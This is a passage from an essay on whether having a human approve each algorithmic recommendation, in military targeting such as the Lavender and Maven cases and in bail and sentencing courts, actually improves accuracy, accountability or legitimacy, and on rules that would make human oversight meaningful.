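Reserving a decision for a human may not even make that person feel responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group, and blocked the rest. Participants with only one action available felt less responsible for a crash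 than everyone else, but they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible.

An officer who can only approve or refuse a name is in much the same position as the group with one option, which refused the AI's choice in about 3% of decisions. In the experiment's final emergency, every action led to a crash. People with several options still felt more responsible than people with one, though some of them had also crashed the drone earlier through their own choices. The experiment measured feelings about an imaginary crash, so it is weak evidence about guilt. But an organisation could use the same effect to make its reviewers feel more responsible, by giving them options that don't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this.

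### Whether commanders and legislators remain answerable

Defenders of reserving decisions for humans can reply that responsibility extends beyond the last person to sign, to the commanders who chose the system and the legislators who allowed it.

+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* supports this reply. The article appeared soon after the magazine's investigation of Lavender, when some commentators imagined weapons that had escaped human control. Experts in law and technology told the magazine that people had made the decisions behind the destruction. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that people decide how an army uses such systems, and the technology reporter Brian Merchant said the problem is "what the AI lets militaries do". The article also holds technology companies responsible, including Google, whose photo software Israeli troops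 reportedly used to identify people in Gaza.

I think the article is right that senior officers made the most important choices. They decided to attack junior militants at home and accepted many more civilian deaths. Those policies would have killed large numbers of civilians even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct.

But this is a poor argument for having a human approve each strike. The senior officers would be just as answerable for their policies if a machine had approved every name. Individual approvals may even make it harder to hold those officers to account, because somebody much more junior has signed off on each strike.

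This kind of responsibility is also hard to establish in court. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask whether the programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors are criminally responsible when AI leads people to make a targeting mistake. According to Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin thinks that the law still applies but that violations become much harder to trace and attribute when so many people contribute to them.

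Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, argues that algorithmic targeting makes the basis of a decision unknowable to commanders, lawyers and courts. That may be true of some systems, but it does not fit the best-known failures well. The Minab school was apparently on the target list because of an outdated database entry, a cause anyone could understand. In Gaza, officers reportedly did not have to look at the raw intelligence. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque.

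*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* also distinguishes a record of how a system reached its output from a person who must answer for the result. An approver can help connect the two by testifying about what was known at the time. But the record would have to cover more than the signature. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with drone swarms in emergencies, recommends logging what the operator could see when approving a decision. At Minab, such a log could show whether the warnings about old intelligence reached the officer who approved the strike.

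### A veto for extreme cases

A reviewer's detection rate can greatly understate the value of their veto, because someone who misses nearly every ordinary error might still stop a disaster. Suppose software wrongly recommends 1,000 strikes. Of these, 999 would each kill two civilians, and one would destroy a full hospital and kill 500. A reviewer who stops only the hospital strike catches 0.1% of the errors but prevents a fifth of the deaths.

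The veto works only if the extreme case looks extreme to the reviewer. A hospital correctly labeled in the database would probably alarm almost anyone. The school in Minab was also an extreme case, but the database listed it as part of a naval base.

People who rarely have to step in may also do it badly. Elish describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the Atlantic about four minutes later. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they mainly monitored the computers. Elish cites research showing that skills fade when automation takes over, but notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

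A human veto can also make things worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, instruments misled operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

A veto for emergencies is still worth having, but the evidence from aviation suggests that it needs regular practice and good instruments. An army could rehearse it by occasionally sending commanders a realistic file on a protected building and seeing whether they stop the strike. If they rarely do, their formal veto offers little protection.

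### A limit set by human time

Human approval could be useful because people are slow. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role and give the example of requiring a human to approve each high-speed financial trade. In war, requiring a human signature might limit the number of strikes.

How low the cap is depends on how long each approval takes:

| Time per approval | Approvals by one officer in an eight-hour shift |
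|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 |
| 3 minutes | 160 |
| 1 hour | 8 |

An army that wants more strikes can shorten its reviews, as Israeli officers say theirs did, or assign more reviewers. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration reported by Task & Purpose that American forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Reviewing each target for an hour would have taken about 63 officers working eight-hour days, a number the US military could easily supply.

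Human time limited the number of targets much more when people had to find each one themselves. Software such as the Gospel removed that limit. People still approved the targets, but this took much less time than finding them had.

Limiting volume therefore requires a separate rule, such as a minimum review time or a maximum number of approvals per officer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends intervening earlier, by restricting where armies may use AI in a decision. That restriction would be harder to weaken than a minimum review time, because the pressure to approve quickly comes mostly after the software has filled the list.

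### Legitimacy and dignity

People may accept a decision more readily if a human made it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman, which found that a legal decision seemed less legitimate as AI played a larger part in it. But perceived legitimacy depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it, which a human's final approval does not change.

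The study also measured perceived legitimacy. If human approval is nominal, the public is trusting a judgement that nobody made, and reserving the decision for a human does harm by hiding that.

A judge can earn some of this trust by giving reasons that the defendant can dispute or challenge in a higher court. Crootof and colleagues point out that giving reasons requires insight into the machine's recommendation but not the power to change it. A clerk who could explain a risk score honestly would therefore help the defendant, even without any discretion. People killed in a strike get no explanation beforehand, so in targeting only the public or the survivors could benefit, after the strike.

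Some people think letting a machine decide something so serious about a person is degrading in itself. In the +972 article, Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy says that Israel's systems "turn Palestinians into numbers". Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument for adding a human. In the strong version, a human presence makes the decision more humane whatever the person does. I find this hard to believe of an officer who listens for a male voice and moves on. In the weaker version, the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the individual's circumstances or hearing an objection. That version is more convincing, but it again depends on the human actually making a decision.

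These benefits weaken premise 1 but do not refute it. A veto can be far more valuable than one would expect from its detection rate, and an honest explanation has value even when the human has no power to refuse. The other benefits mostly require a real decision or a separate rule.

### Why judges depart from advice so often

Premise 3 fits some of the testimony from Gaza but not American bail courts. Judges there have heavy caseloads and often only minutes for each defendant, yet they frequently reject the software's advice. Volume and speed therefore do not always reduce a decision reserved for a human to mere approval of that advice.

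It is less clear why courts seem to differ from armies. Nobody has published how often officers reject proposed targets, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. The explanations below for this difference are all conjecture, although researchers have tested parts of some of them within courts.

| Possible explanation | Relevant evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide in public | Kentucky judges often rejected advice over the phone | Untested, and not necessary for frequent departures |
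| Opposing lawyers challenge the advice | Utah judges heard only from the police and approved 98% of search warrants | Untested; the two tasks differ in other ways |
| A higher court can reverse the decision | Catalan prisoners can hardly appeal against their risk scores, and officials report very high agreement | Untested; one example |
| Judges have more time | Bail hearings and warrant reviews often take minutes | Untested, and doubtful |
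| Refusing costs a judge less than an officer | Advice made Kentucky judges more lenient even in the easiest cases | Partly tested in courts, untested in armies |

Opposing lawyers are a plausible part of the answer. A bail judge may hear a prosecutor argue for detention and a public defender argue for release, and either can challenge the score. In a warrant application, the judge hears only the officer's side, much as a commander sees only the case for a strike. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of poor review. Kentucky's judges also rejected a lot of advice after only a short call from a pretrial officer.

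An army could test this explanation with little effort. It could have an officer argue against a randomly chosen half of the proposed targets, plant known errors in both halves, and compare how many of those errors the commander rejects in each.

Appeals may do more to correct decisions than to encourage careful ones. A court can release a defendant whom a judge wrongly detained, though it can't give back the days in jail. Nobody can reverse a strike. If anything, this should make officers more careful than judges, so the lack of an appeal does little to explain careless approval unless officers also expect that nobody will examine their mistakes.

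Caseload is the weakest of these explanations, because some judges are probably as rushed as some intelligence officers.

I would put the most weight on who is harmed by a refusal. When a judge rejects advice to release someone, the defendant stays in jail and the judge is fairly safe from criticism. An officer who rejects a target denies superiors something they asked for. The person spared will never know, and so can't complain if the next officer approves the same name. Albright's results from Kentucky fit this explanation but do not prove it.

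Even in courts, blame does not fully explain when judges reject advice. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied rejected advice to detain much more often than advice to release, even though rejecting advice to detain exposed them to more criticism. Judges may also depart from advice because they decided bail for years without it and still have their own habits, which an officer who has never heard of the man on the screen lacks.

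Serving Israeli soldiers showed an aversion to software in experiments, where no superior was demanding targets. This also hints that the organisation matters more than any natural deference to machines.

The evidence from the courts therefore refutes premise 3 as a general rule. But it gives less support to anyone who values human decisions for their accuracy. Like the mid-Atlantic study, Green's review of the wider evidence suggests that American judges usually make decisions worse when they depart from algorithmic advice.

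### Whether oversight rules protect flawed tools

The sceptic concludes that reserving a decision for a human does little. Green goes further, arguing that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because they reassure people that a flawed tool is safe to use and shift the blame for its mistakes from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it.

Green's main example from the courts is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing. The court knew of concerns that the tool was inaccurate and biased. It required written warnings with each score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

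Green sees a contradiction here. There is no reason to show a judge a score that isn't allowed to change the sentence, and scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. I think this is slightly unfair to the court, which could consistently hold that scores may influence some sentences and that this one did not change Loomis's. But Green is right that the court offered no good evidence that judges can correct the tool's errors. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, which found that warnings of the kind the court required had limited effects.

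In a clearer case, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, even an excellent detective could not make the system safe. Suppose he rejects nine in ten of the wrong matches and none of the right ones. He would keep about 10 wrong matches and 4 right ones, so about 70% of his remaining suspects would be innocent. The chief had more power than the detective to prevent such arrests, because the chief could have stopped using the software.

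Green also argues that better oversight would not solve the whole problem. Some critics of facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and they would have a harder time stopping it if reviewers caught every false match. This part of the argument will convince only people who already think the tool is unjust, because someone who supports accurate facial recognition would see catching every false match as a success.

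There is good evidence that officials defend their tools by pointing to human oversight. All ten documents that Green examined on American risk assessments, in criminal justice and child welfare, emphasise human discretion. Pentagon officials have made a similar point about Maven since the Minab strike. It is harder to show that the reassurance changes what governments do. Courts and armies might have adopted the same software without a promise of oversight, and we cannot tell from Green's survey of policies how often that would have happened.

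Green proposes making institutions answer for their choice of tool. An agency would have to show that people can oversee the tool, give a written justification for adopting it, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology. An army could not publish everything about its targeting software, but a legislative committee could review the evidence in private. If the committee was willing to reject software, this would do more to hold leaders to account than requiring another person to sign off on each target.

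### Saying what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues agree that people often fail as overseers, but they don't conclude that human involvement is useless. They argue that nobody can judge whether it works without first saying what the human is supposed to do. They criticise lawmakers for adding a person to do what people do better than machines and assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. It can just as easily combine human slowness and bias with the machine's rigidity.

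They identify nine roles for a human: correcting errors, acting as a backstop when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, serving as proof that somebody has done something, slowing the process down, keeping a job, and helping users deal with the system. They suspect that many people who oversee algorithms are now there mainly to show that somebody has done something.

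The distinction matters because each role needs different powers and a different test:

| Role | What the human needs | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Power to change the result, and separate information | Plant known errors and count refusals |
| Stop a disaster | Power to halt the system, and practice | Run unannounced drills |
| Give reasons | Insight into the recommendation | Compare the stated reasons with the file |
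| Take responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time | Check what happened after past mistakes |
| Slow the process | A minimum time or a cap on cases | Count approvals per hour |

This partly answers Green. Evidence that people miss errors counts against using them to correct errors, but it does not show that they are useless for slowing a process or giving reasons. The same point also answers the sceptic's first premise, since an approval may have a purpose that a detection rate does not measure.

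This answer is risky, though, because if a law never states the role, an agency can always find one that its reviewers seem to fill. After a mistaken strike, officials could say that the officer was there to take responsibility. If nobody is then punished, they could say that the officer was there to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state the role in advance, or at least to require a system's designers and users to state it. They doubt that designers would willingly admit to needing somebody to blame.

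Current military rules are mostly vague about the human's role. The House bill on autonomous weapons would accept several forms of human involvement, worded so loosely that they could describe almost any of the nine roles. An international declaration on military AI calls for commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* more usefully interprets appropriate care as a conscious decision about a particular situation, informed by what the system does, the commander's training on it and knowledge of the target.

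A more specific rule could, for example, require the approving officer to rule out civilian use of the target from a source independent of the target database. The officer would then have one kind of error to catch and the information needed to catch it. If the officer also had to record that source, an investigator could later check it, which is much harder under a rule that only requires a human to approve the strike.
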